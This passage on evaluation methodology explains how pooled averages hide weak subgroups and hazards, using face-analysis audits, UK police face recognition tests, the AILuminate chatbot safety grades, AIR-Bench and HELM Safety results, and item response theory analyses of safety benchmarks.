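A careful reader could have worked this out from the separate figures, but only by knowing how many people of each kind were in the test. Women were 44.6% of the faces and lighter-skinned people 53.6%. Even if every error on a lighter-skinned face had been an error on a woman, the remaining errors on women must all have fallen on darker-skinned women, who were 21.3% of the faces. Their error rate was therefore at least

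$$\frac{0.446 \times 10.7 - 0.536 \times 0.7}{0.213} \approx 20.6\%.$$

This lower limit is so close to the true figure because Microsoft's product made almost no errors on lighter-skinned faces. Separate breakdowns by sex and by skin type can be much less informative. The following example uses two invented products, each tested on equal numbers of people from the four groups.

| Error rate, % | First product | Second product |
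|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20 | 40 |
| Darker-skinned men | 20 | 0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20 | 0 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0 | 20 |

Both products have an error rate of 20% for women, 10% for men, 20% for darker skin and 10% for lighter skin. These figures don't show that the second product fails darker-skinned women twice as often as the first. A buyer who set a 30% limit on the error rate for any group would accept the first product and reject the second.

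### The mix of faces in the test

A pooled error rate is an average of the group error rates, weighted by each group's share of the test. It therefore changes with the mix of faces, even if the software stays the same (an average over several hazards has the same weakness). The effect is large here, as the next table shows by applying the error rates from the parliamentary photographs to the mix of people in each of the two older benchmarks.

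| Mix of faces | Share of darker-skinned women, % | Microsoft error, % | IBM error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Parliaments | 21.3 | 6.3 | 12.1 |
| Adience | 7.4 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| IJB-A | 4.4 | 2.2 | 5.1 |

With the IJB-A mix, Microsoft's error rate would be about a third of what the audit found. Actual error rates on those benchmarks would probably be higher than the table's, because their photographs vary more in pose and lighting, but the table shows the effect of the mix alone.

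The mix of faces can also change which product looks best. Microsoft had the lowest error rate overall, but Face++ did much better on darker-skinned men. On a set of darker-skinned faces, Face++ would make fewer errors than Microsoft if women made up less than about 28% of the set. A buyer who knows the error rates for all four groups can work out which product suits its own users, instead of relying on the pooled rates and assuming that its users resemble the people in the test.

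### What the vendors did

The auditors sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them in February 2018. All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the new versions on the same photographs in August 2018. The gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Overall error also fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies didn't have to give up overall accuracy to help the worst group.

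There is good evidence that the separated results influenced these decisions. Both IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates, and the largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out. It is harder to say how much the companies would have improved without the audit. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. But nobody had measured these products in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown.

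In Amazon's results, too, the overall error rate was a poor guide to the error rate for the worst group. Amazon's overall error rate was 8.7%, more than a quarter lower than IBM's in 2017, but its error rate for darker-skinned women was only about a tenth lower than IBM's for the same group.

Error rates also depend on which results are counted. IBM ran its own version of the audit on its new product, counting only the faces on which its software was at least 99% confident. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the re-audit reported 17.0%.

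### Tests of face recognition

Sex classification puts a face into one of two classes. Face recognition decides whether photographs show the same person, either by comparing two photographs or by searching a database. A company can fix one without fixing the other. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the accuracy of most face recognition algorithms differed between demographic groups.

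British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the search algorithm with photographs of 401 volunteers and a test database of about 180,000 images. With no minimum similarity score, the correct person ranked first in 99.9% of searches for people in that database.

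The group differences appeared in searches for people who were not in the database, where any match is false. At a minimum similarity score of 0.8, the algorithm returned a false match in 3.8% of searches for women and 5.5% of searches for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. As in the 2018 audit, the separate breakdowns gave error rates well below that of the worst combined group.

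Raising the minimum score to 0.9 removed all false matches in the test, but the algorithm then found the right person in only 91.9% of searches. The police therefore had to choose between missing suspects and listing innocent people, and they could not tell from the pooled accuracy figure who would be harmed by their choice.

The response was mixed. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the government had bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups, and had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. But *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that forces had successfully pressed to use the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says the inspectorate later found that police were still using the algorithm.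 Police who mainly want leads can prefer different settings from people who risk a wrongful arrest, even when both groups have read the same breakdown.

Some people who might have acted on the breakdown didn't have it. The laboratory had found the problem in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the problem only in late 2025.

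The laboratory published a more recent official test, with a better result, in March 2026. It covered the Corsight software that Essex Police use to compare passing faces with a watchlist. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences by sex, ethnicity or the combination of the two, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. With a watchlist of 18,000 images, the software raised a false match about once in 5,700 cases.

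A University of Cambridge study that tested the same software in the street suggested the opposite. ZDNet Korea's *UK police suspend live facial recognition amid racial bias controversy* (2026) reports that four of the six false identifications among 188 volunteers were of Black participants, who accounted for 23.8% of the observations. Essex Police paused their use of the system after considering both studies. The result for one group changed their decision, although the overall number of false identifications was very low.

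### Publishing the result for each item

Buolamwini and Gebru had to collect and label their own photographs before they could find the problem. To make such work easier, Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators to break results down by any feature that they expect to matter or that earlier work has shown to matter, and to design tests in which those features vary systematically. They also ask evaluators to publish the result on every test item, with the item's labels. Other researchers could then add labels that the original evaluators hadn't thought of, if they had access to the items.

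Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Position*, with an example of a category that nobody had planned. One part of the BabiQA benchmark consists of 1,000 short puzzles about which animal is afraid of which, meant to test simple deduction. The researchers grouped puzzles that the same models tended to get right and found three clusters, which largely matched the animal named in the correct answer. Some of the difference between models therefore seems to come from a preference for certain animals rather than skill at deduction. A single benchmark score merges the two, and the researchers could separate them only by looking at item-level results. They have since gathered more than 8 million such results, on over 225,000 items, in a public collection called OpenEval.

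One objection is that published test items leak into training data, after which a high score may reflect memory. Some researchers therefore want to encrypt test items or keep them behind closed interfaces. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy gives an advantage to whoever holds the items, and that open results help outsiders detect leaks. This is only partly convincing, because detecting a leak doesn't restore the test. A compromise is to publish the labels and result for each item but not the item itself, although nobody could then add a new label later. For the 2018 audit, 1,270 rows with sex, skin type and the product's answer would have been enough to find the worst combination.

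Privacy is a more serious obstacle when the items are people. Burnell and colleagues accept that some results must stay private for this reason. Removing the photographs doesn't always solve the problem. Only one of the 197 Finnish members of parliament in the benchmark (0.5%) was a darker-skinned woman, so a row that gave country, sex and skin type would reveal how the software classified her. Merging the countries would protect her much better and still preserve the four groups that mattered.

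The remaining objection is that readers given detailed results can search until they find a group with bad ones. If a product treats everyone equally and a reader runs 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Small groups make this worse because their results are noisy. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the features in advance where possible, using large and varied tests, and correcting for the number of comparisons. The National Physical Laboratory points out that such corrections make it easier to miss a real difference.

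The Essex result is borderline. If false identifications fell on participants at random, four or more of the six would be of Black participants about 3% of the time. That meets the usual 5% threshold for a group chosen in advance, but not after the simplest correction for looking at even two groups. The result may still have justified a pause, which the police could reverse after further tests. A permanent decision would need stronger evidence, preferably from new participants. The 2019 re-audit doesn't fully meet that standard either, since it used the same 1,270 faces as the original audit, and companies could have tuned their products to do well on them.

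## One safety grade from many hazards

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, publishes a safety benchmark for chatbots called AILuminate. It tests a system on 12 hazards and reports a grade for each, and an overall grade. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) intend the overall grade to help non-technical people answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release or buy a system. The hazard grades are for experts who want to know where a system is strong or weak, and for developers deciding what to fix.

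The errors in the face analysis audits were all of the same kind and differed only in whom they affected. Hazards also differ in how much harm a single failure can do, so they are harder to combine fairly into one grade.

### How a system gets its grade

Five of the hazards are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Another five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The remaining two, sexual content and specialized advice, are contextual, because they do harm in some products but not others. Erotic conversation may be a feature of a chatbot for adults but is unacceptable in one for children.

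The official test has 12,000 prompts in each language, 1,000 for each hazard. MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers can't tune their systems to them. The prompts represent naive users, who ask outright for something harmful, and knowledgeable users, who add a pretext, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. Neither kind of user is an expert attacker, and every conversation ends after one reply.

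Several language models then judge whether each reply violates the benchmark's standard, and an undisclosed rule combines their judgments. MLCommons fine-tuned some of these evaluators on replies labelled by majority vote of three human raters. It also adjusted the confidence thresholds for classifying a reply as safe or unsafe. The aim was to miss as few violations as possible, but the result is a high rate of false alarms.

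This step already merges grades, since each reply is marked only as violating the standard or not. Working instructions for a nerve agent count as one violation, and so does giving someone voting times and locations without a disclaimer, under the rules on specialized advice. Ghosh and colleagues mention a graded scale as a possible improvement.

The score $S$ is the percentage of replies that violate the standard. To turn it into a grade, MLCommons compares it with the score of a reference system:

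$$S^* = \frac{S_{\text{system}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}.$$

The reference is a composite of the two best-scoring models that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. For each hazard, and overall, MLCommons uses the worse of their two scores. At least two small open models will therefore always earn Good or better.

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | $S$ is at most 0.1% |
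| Very Good | $S^*$ is at most 0.5 |
| Good | $S^*$ is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | $S^*$ is from 1.5 up to 3 |
| Poor | $S^*$ is 3 or more |

The overall grade comes from the same calculation applied to all 12,000 replies together. Because every hazard has the same number of prompts, the overall score is the plain average of the 12 hazard scores.

### From the worst hazard to the average

An earlier trial version used the opposite rule. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) graded seven hazards on a five-point scale from low to high risk and made the worst hazard grade the overall grade. They considered using the best or most frequent grade instead, but chose the worst to minimize the risk of overstating a system's safety. They tested 13 models but didn't name them because they didn't consider the trial version fit for judging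 real systems. Five models were high risk overall, but only three of those were high risk on every hazard.

In that version, the worst-category rule kept prompts about hate from dominating the grade. About 63% of the 43,090 prompts were about hate, because the researchers had repeated the same templates for many protected groups, and only 5% were about indiscriminate weapons. A pooled score would have mostly measured responses to the hate prompts. Version 1.0 avoids this imbalance by giving each hazard 1,000 prompts, but that also fixes each hazard's weight at one twelfth, regardless of its severity.

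However, the rule means that errors on a single hazard can decide the overall grade. Version 0.5 relied on one evaluator, LlamaGuard. Human annotators checked 660 replies that it had flagged as unsafe and agreed that only 358 were unsafe.

Vidgen and colleagues set the boundaries between grades by comparison with reference models, plus one fixed cutoff of 0.1% for the best grade on every hazard. They also considered using only fixed cutoffs, which would be easy to understand. But they thought the cutoffs would probably have to differ by hazard, since some hazards, such as child abuse material, carry an extremely high risk of harm, and they saw too little evidence to set them. Ranking the models against one another would have been simple but would not have measured how dangerous any of them was.

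Version 1.0 keeps this combination but replaces the 2024 trial's worst-category rule with the pooled average, which has determined the overall grade since. Version 1.1, which covers French as well as English, uses the same five grades, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* In mid-2026 MLCommons still described its safety benchmark as version 1.0, with an unchanged grading scale. A draft companion benchmark, which tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), uses the same grading logic.

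### Boundaries that follow small models

Boundaries based on a reference system vary by hazard according to how well small open models perform, not how much harm a violation does. The published report for Claude 3.5 Haiku, MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, gives the English boundaries in percent. The French ones are in MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*. For the seven hazards that both versions tested, the next table shows the highest violation rate that still earns the second-best grade, which in both versions is half the reference rate.

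| Hazard | Version 0.5, % | Version 1.0 English, % | Version 1.0 French, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0.15 | 12.2 | 15.1 |
| Violent crimes | 0.25 | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Non-violent crimes | 0.35 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 0.45 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.45 | 7.5 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 0.65 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Sex-related crimes | 1.50 | 7.8 | 10.2 |

The two versions used different prompts and evaluators, so the general rise doesn't mean that models became less safe. The change in the order of the hazards is more informative. Indiscriminate weapons had the strictest boundary in version 0.5 and have the loosest of all 12 hazards in the English version 1.0, while hate now has the strictest. This happened because the reference models did worse on the new weapons prompts than on the new hate prompts, not because anyone decided that help with weapons had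 become more tolerable than hateful language.

As a result, a system can violate the standard on 36% of the English weapons prompts and still earn Good for that hazard. MLCommons describes Good as the minimum acceptable level of safety at present. The grade becomes Poor only when the violation rate reaches about 73%, or 90% in French.

False alarms probably make the measured violation rates higher than the true ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the effect on grades is much smaller, because the reference system's score contains the same bias. They are partly right, but shared false alarms also push the ratio of two scores towards one. Suppose the evaluator catches every violation and wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies. If the reference system violates the standard 2% of the time and another system 6% of the time, their measured rates are 6.9% and 10.7%. The second system's true rate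 is three times the reference rate, which should earn it Poor, but the measured ratio is 1.55, so it gets Fair.

### Two models one violation apart

Suppose two hypothetical models take the English test, with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Model A violates the standard on 0.1% of prompts for each of 11 hazards and on 6% for the twelfth. Model B violates it on 0.6% of prompts for every hazard. A has 71 violations and B has 72, so their averages are 0.59% and 0.60%, and A ranks as safer by a single reply in 12,000.

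Whether A really is safer depends on its weak hazard. If a violation there does $k$ times as much harm as a violation elsewhere, the total harm from the test replies, if real users received them, would be

$$\text{A: } 11 + 60k, \qquad \text{B: } 66 + 6k.$$

A does more harm than B when $k$ exceeds 55/54, or about 1.02. If the weak hazard is indiscriminate weapons and $k$ is 100, A does about nine times as much harm as B. If the weak hazard is specialized advice and $k$ is 0.1, A does about a quarter as much harm as B. A ranking by the highest violation rate would put B first both times, which is wrong for specialized advice. The average treats all violations as equally harmful. The worst-category rule also ignores severity, unless the boundaries account for it.

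The published boundaries hardly distinguish the two models. Under version 1.0, A earns Excellent on 11 hazards, and its 6% on the twelfth earns Very Good, or Good if that hazard is hate. B earns Very Good on all 12. If A's weak hazard is weapons, its hazard grades look better than B's, although A helped with weapons ten times as often as B.

The hazard boundaries imply reference rates that average 18.7% over the 12 hazards. The overall reference rate is the worse of the two reference models' own averages, so it can't be above 18.7% or below half of that. The limit for Very Good overall must therefore be between about 4.7% and 9.4%, and both graded models are far below it.

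The next table shows the overall grades under each rule and set of boundaries if A's weak hazard is weapons. For version 0.5, the averages are compared with that version's overall reference rate of 1.2%, and the worst-category rule covers only the seven hazards in that version.

| Boundaries | Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | Average | Very Good | Very Good |
| Version 1.0 | Worst hazard | Very Good | Very Good |
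| Version 0.5 | Average | Moderate-low risk | Moderate-low risk |
| Version 0.5 | Worst hazard | High risk | Moderate-high risk |

Separating these models would therefore require both going back to the worst-category rule and setting a stricter boundary for weapons.

As a more extreme example, suppose a chatbot complies with every weapons prompt and refuses everything else. Its overall score is 8.3%, and the overall limit for Good is at least 14%, so it would earn Good or better if the grade depended only on the average.

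### How well the grades serve their two purposes

The hazard grades are reasonably good for diagnosis. In the extreme case, anyone who opened the detailed report would see a grade of Poor for weapons. Developers can't see which official prompts their system failed, but they can run a practice test with 12,000 similar prompts and examine the failures.

MLCommons counts each violation against the hazard that the prompt was written for, whatever the reply contains. This can make the hazard grades misleading. If a prompt meant to elicit defamation produces instructions for fraud, the violation lowers the defamation grade, and a developer could spend time fixing the wrong problem. The overall grade avoids this weakness because the overall score is the same wherever the violation is counted.

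The overall grade serves its purpose less well. It suits a buyer whose losses depend mainly on the total number of violations, such as a company that expects each violation to bring a similar complaint and cost about the same, but not a buyer who would reject a model over one hazard. The grade's intended readers are also the least likely to look further. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives Very Good to both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 9b, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. A reader who stops at that grade can't tell whether the two models fail on the same hazards.

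The average can also be too harsh. The benchmark's written standard lets people leave out a contextual hazard that doesn't matter for their product, but an official test must include all 12 hazards. A chatbot for adults that produces erotic content on every sexual content prompt and refuses everything else gets the same 8.3% as the chatbot that helps with every weapons prompt. The buyer of the adult chatbot may not consider the erotic content a problem.

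One remedy would be to keep the average but add limits for a few critical hazards, based on the harm each can do. With a limit of 1% for indiscriminate weapons, A would fail and B would pass. Somebody would have to choose the hazards and limits with little evidence, a difficulty developers also face when they define their own risk levels. Using a reference system doesn't avoid this choice, because the limits then depend on whichever small models happen to score best.

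### Averages and weak spots in published results

Real models have weak areas that their averages conceal. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested 20 commercial models in ten areas, with 25 prompts in each. Contreras works for Aymara, whose evaluation tool wrote the prompts and scored the replies. Contreras concludes that such tools are essential, so the company had a commercial interest in finding failures, although Contreras checked a sample of the scores against human judgments.

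The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. Across all models, the mean was 95.7% for misinformation but only 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. With a mean that low, at least 11 of the 20 models must have failed most of the privacy prompts, yet every model passed more than half of the prompts overall. A model could fail all 25 privacy prompts and still average 90%, so even the best average in the study gives no assurance about privacy.

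The low privacy scores are hard to interpret, partly because the privacy domain merges two hazards. Its policy forbids both revealing a real person's private details and writing anything falsely attributed to a real person, so a model fails if it gives out a home address or writes a mock speech for a politician. The domains may also differ in difficulty, since Contreras gave the prompt generator extra instructions or examples for hate speech, copyright and sexual content, but not for the other seven. Ranking the models by their worst domain would probably do little more than rank them on privacy. Comparing each score with a reference system's, as AILuminate does, partly corrects for differences in difficulty, because hard prompts lower the reference system's score too.

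An average can rank models correctly and still give a false impression of how safe they are. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) combines five tests, including one of social bias, one of plainly harmful requests, and HarmBench, which measures resistance to jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports November 2025 results for six models in *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). Every model scored at least 0.92 out of 1 on the other four tests, but HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98.

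| Model | Average | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Ranking the models by their lowest score gives the same order, except that it breaks the tie between Gemini and Llama. A buyer who wants the best of the six can therefore rely on the average alone. But a buyer who accepts any model that averages above 0.90 would accept two that score much lower than that against jailbreaks. The single AILuminate grade is meant for this kind of yes-or-no decision.

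### When there are hundreds of categories

AIR-Bench 2024 divides risks far more finely than AILuminate. It has 314 risk categories, based on government regulations and company policies, arranged under 45 broader categories and then four large groups. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives eight models' scores on the four groups, so readers can compare a ranking by average score with a ranking by worst group score.

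| Model | Average | Worst group | Rank by average | Rank by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.61 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.64 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.55 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.29 | 6 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 7 | 8 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 8 | 6 |

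The rankings are similar. Qwen3 and Gemini change places, and Grok-4 rises from last to sixth, but the worst-group scores of the bottom three models are within 0.02 of one another. For seven of the eight models, the worst group is system and operational risks, which includes cybersecurity and unsafe automated decisions. GPT-5's worst group is content safety. GPT-5 comes first in both rankings, but a buyer who cares most about content safety might prefer Claude, which scored 0.88 in that group against GPT-5's 0.83.

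This comparison is a weak test of the worst-category rule, because each group score is an average over many categories. Splitting a group can never raise the worst score, since at least one of the parts must score no better than the group. A model with 0.81 for system and operational risks could still score zero in one of the narrow categories inside that group.

With 314 categories, the rule would have the opposite problem. Most models would probably fail badly in at least one category, if only because of one odd prompt or an evaluator's mistake, and a verdict that is the same for nearly every model doesn't help in choosing between them. Each category would also have too few prompts to measure a low violation rate, since AILuminate's 12,000 prompts would come to about 38 per category.

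An average also depends on how the categories are grouped. The AIR-Bench averages in the table weight the four groups equally, but system and operational risks cover only six of the 45 broader categories, while content safety covers 17. Weighting each group by its number of broader categories would erase GPT-5's lead over Claude, with both scoring about 0.91.

Fine-grained categories are more useful when readers merge them themselves. A bank and a school could each choose its own short list of risks before seeing the scores, then grade the system by its worst score on that list.

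## When two test categories measure the same thing

A bank or school that writes its own short list of risks has to decide which categories it can merge. Category names are a poor guide, because two hazards that sound different may depend on the same behavior, and a single hazard may involve several behaviors. Evaluators can instead check, across many models, whether those that do better in one category also do better in the other.

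### Item response theory

Different pass rates don't prove that two categories measure different things, because one category may simply have harder questions. Item response theory, a method from the design of human exams, separates the two explanations. It assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty and a discrimination, and estimates all of them from the record of which models passed which questions. In the two-parameter version, which Hofmann and colleagues used to pick their test items, the probability that model $i$ passes question $j$ is

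$$P_{ij} = \sigma\left(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, and the difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a model passes the question half the time. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. If a question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 3, a model with ability 1 passes it 95% of the time and a model with ability −1 only 5%. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the question barely separates the two models.

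Suppose three models pass 90%, 80% and 70% of the questions in one category and 60%, 40% and 28% in another. A single ability can explain both sets of results, with the second category harder by the same amount for every model. If the pass rates in the second category were 28%, 40% and 60%, no single ability on which higher is better in both categories would fit. The multidimensional version of the theory therefore allows each model several abilities, and each question can depend on any mixture of them:

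$$P_{ij} = \sigma\Big(\sum_k a_{jk}(\theta_{ik} - b_{jk})\Big).$$

### What BenchMIRT found

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, applies the multidimensional version to 16 benchmarks at once. Six test general reasoning, and ten come from the safety suite for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 open-weight language models on more than 34,000 questions, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. Two main abilities emerged, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety, and the same two appeared each time it repeated the analysis from scratch.

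The next table shows how closely some benchmark scores track each ability across the 100 models. It gives the safety correlations without their signs, because the direction of a fitted ability is arbitrary.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | 0.90 |
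| StrongReject | Safety | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride, and a model has to keep track of who is who before a stereotype about age can affect its answer. A low BBQ score may therefore partly reflect weak reasoning.

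WMDP tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model scores well by lacking that knowledge or refusing to provide it. Models that reason better tend to have more of this knowledge, so they score worse. Suppose a new version of a model reasons better and also refuses more harmful requests. Its WMDP score falls from 60 to 40 and its HarmBench score rises from 70 to 90. The average of the two stays at 65, so it shows neither the gain in dangerous knowledge nor the increase in refusals. The gain in knowledge could rule out an open-weight release, however often the model refuses.

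BenchMIRT was right 79% of the time when it predicted whether a model would pass a question that Ai2 had held out. A simpler method, which assumes that a model does about as well on each question as on the whole benchmark, was right 70% of the time. This shows that question-level detail helps, but not that BenchMIRT needs to measure two abilities, because the simpler method also ignores how hard each question is. Part of the gain would remain if BenchMIRT measured one ability and adjusted only for difficulty.

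Ai2 also ranked the questions by how well they distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, while keeping a mix of difficulties. The best tenth of the questions gave nearly the same picture of the models' abilities as the full set, and the best half often came closer still. Ai2 tried this on the same 16 benchmarks it had used for fitting, so the result doesn't show that the shorter tests would work as well elsewhere. The merged score, a plain benchmark average, was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on randomly held-out questions.

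### Three kinds of question in HarmBench

HarmBench has direct requests for harmful help, contextual requests that come with background text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material such as song lyrics. In Ai2's analysis, the direct and contextual requests both tracked safety, but the copyright requests tracked it much less.

An analysis of this kind finds its own dimensions, and the researchers name them afterwards. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) objects that dimensions found this way are not a hypothesis that the data could reject. It therefore fixes the categories in advance, following the benchmark's own design, and tests whether they fit the data.

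Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, did both for HarmBench, using results for 81 models on 398 questions from the HELM Safety leaderboard. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the hidden results. They scored the predictions by log loss, the same logarithmic penalty that makes entropy a decision loss; lower is better. The last column of the next table converts log loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the predictions gave to the actual results.

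| Abilities assumed | Log loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One, two-parameter version | 0.470 | 63% |
| One, with a minimum chance of passing each question | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten, found by the analysis | about 0.28 | 75% |
| Three, for direct, contextual and copyright questions | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven, for HarmBench's own harm categories | 0.255 | 77% |

The fairest comparison is between the best one-ability version and the three-ability version. The first row exaggerates the benefit of using several abilities, because a simpler one-ability version that gives every question equal discrimination reached 0.330. The three-ability version still predicted better than the one-ability version in all five random splits of the data. Using seven abilities was hardly any better than using three, which suggests that how a request is made matters about as much as its subject.

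The abilities measured by direct and contextual questions have a correlation of 0.785, while the ability measured by copyright questions has a correlation of 0.451 with the first and 0.603 with the second. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it, and much less on whether it recognizes harm. After they removed the copyright questions, separating direct from contextual questions still improved the predictions, but only from 0.293 to 0.278. Merging direct and contextual questions therefore loses little information about how models differ. Merging copyright questions with them loses more, and a publisher worried about lawsuits would want the copyright results reported separately.

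The merge also affects comparisons between developers. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models that had the same estimated ability on the whole benchmark, and found that they still differed on 13 questions. When the models were instead matched on separate ability estimates for direct, contextual and copyright questions, they differed on only one. Some apparent differences on single questions may therefore come from the merge. But Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the separate estimates could also hide real differences between the companies. The comparison also included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models.

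### One ability with opposite scores

Two categories can depend on the same ability and still be unsuitable for averaging. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, so either could largely replace the other when comparing these models. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous.

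All three benchmarks thus measure how strict a model is, but OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores to more lenient models. A model that refuses everything would score 100 on HarmBench and 0 on OR-Bench-Hard, and a model that answers everything would score 0 and 100. Both would average 50, so a buyer could tell them apart from either score alone but not from the average.

Averaging the whole suite also gives too much weight to behavior that several similar benchmarks measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one ability explained 47% of the variance between models and three explained 77%. They called the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but couldn't clearly settle whether there were two or three.

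### Harmony

These methods need results from many models. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a measure called Harmony that can be calculated for one model at a time. It combines how evenly a benchmark covers its subject with how evenly the model performs across it.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues first sort the questions into clusters without using the benchmark's own labels. For each question, they average the probabilities the model gives to possible next words as it goes through the correct answer. Two questions count as similar if these averages are close, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions. A standard algorithm, spectral clustering, then groups similar questions. They try every number of clusters from 2 to 20 and keep the one that gives the most compact and distinct groups.

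Let $w_i$ be cluster $i$'s share of the questions, $A_i$ the model's accuracy on it, and $\mu$ the overall accuracy. Each of the $k$ clusters gets a weight that shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the overall figure, and Harmony is the entropy of those weights, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$K_i = e^{-\left((A_i-\mu)/b\right)^2}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_iK_i}{\sum_j w_jK_j}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

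The bandwidth $b$ depends on how widely the cluster accuracies spread, with a minimum of 0.02.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Questions on biological concepts dominated ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, so a model that was good at biology could score well despite being weak in physics, chemistry or geography. They then removed between 5% and 50% of the questions from each benchmark, starting with those most similar to others and removing more where Harmony was low. Accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high Harmony but changed significantly on those with low Harmony. The overall score on the low-Harmony benchmarks had therefore depended on how many near-duplicate questions each subject contained.

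Harmony is less useful for deciding whether a particular merge is safe, as some invented cases show.

| Clusters | Accuracy | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Four of equal size | 80% on all | 1.00 |
| One with 70% of the questions, three with 10% each | 80% on all | 0.68 |
| Two of equal size | 90% and 50% | 1.00 |
| Twelve of equal size | 100% on eleven, 0% on one | 0.96 |

In the second case, Harmony is low because the clusters differ in size, even though merging them would hide no difference in accuracy. In the third, Harmony is perfect despite a gap of 40 points because both clusters are equally far from the average. The last case has the same pattern as a chatbot that complies with every weapons prompt and refuses everything else. Low Harmony is therefore a good reason to look at the clusters, but a model can have a serious weakness even when Harmony is high. Comparing two models is also difficult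 because each model's own probabilities determine its clusters.

### What pooling gains

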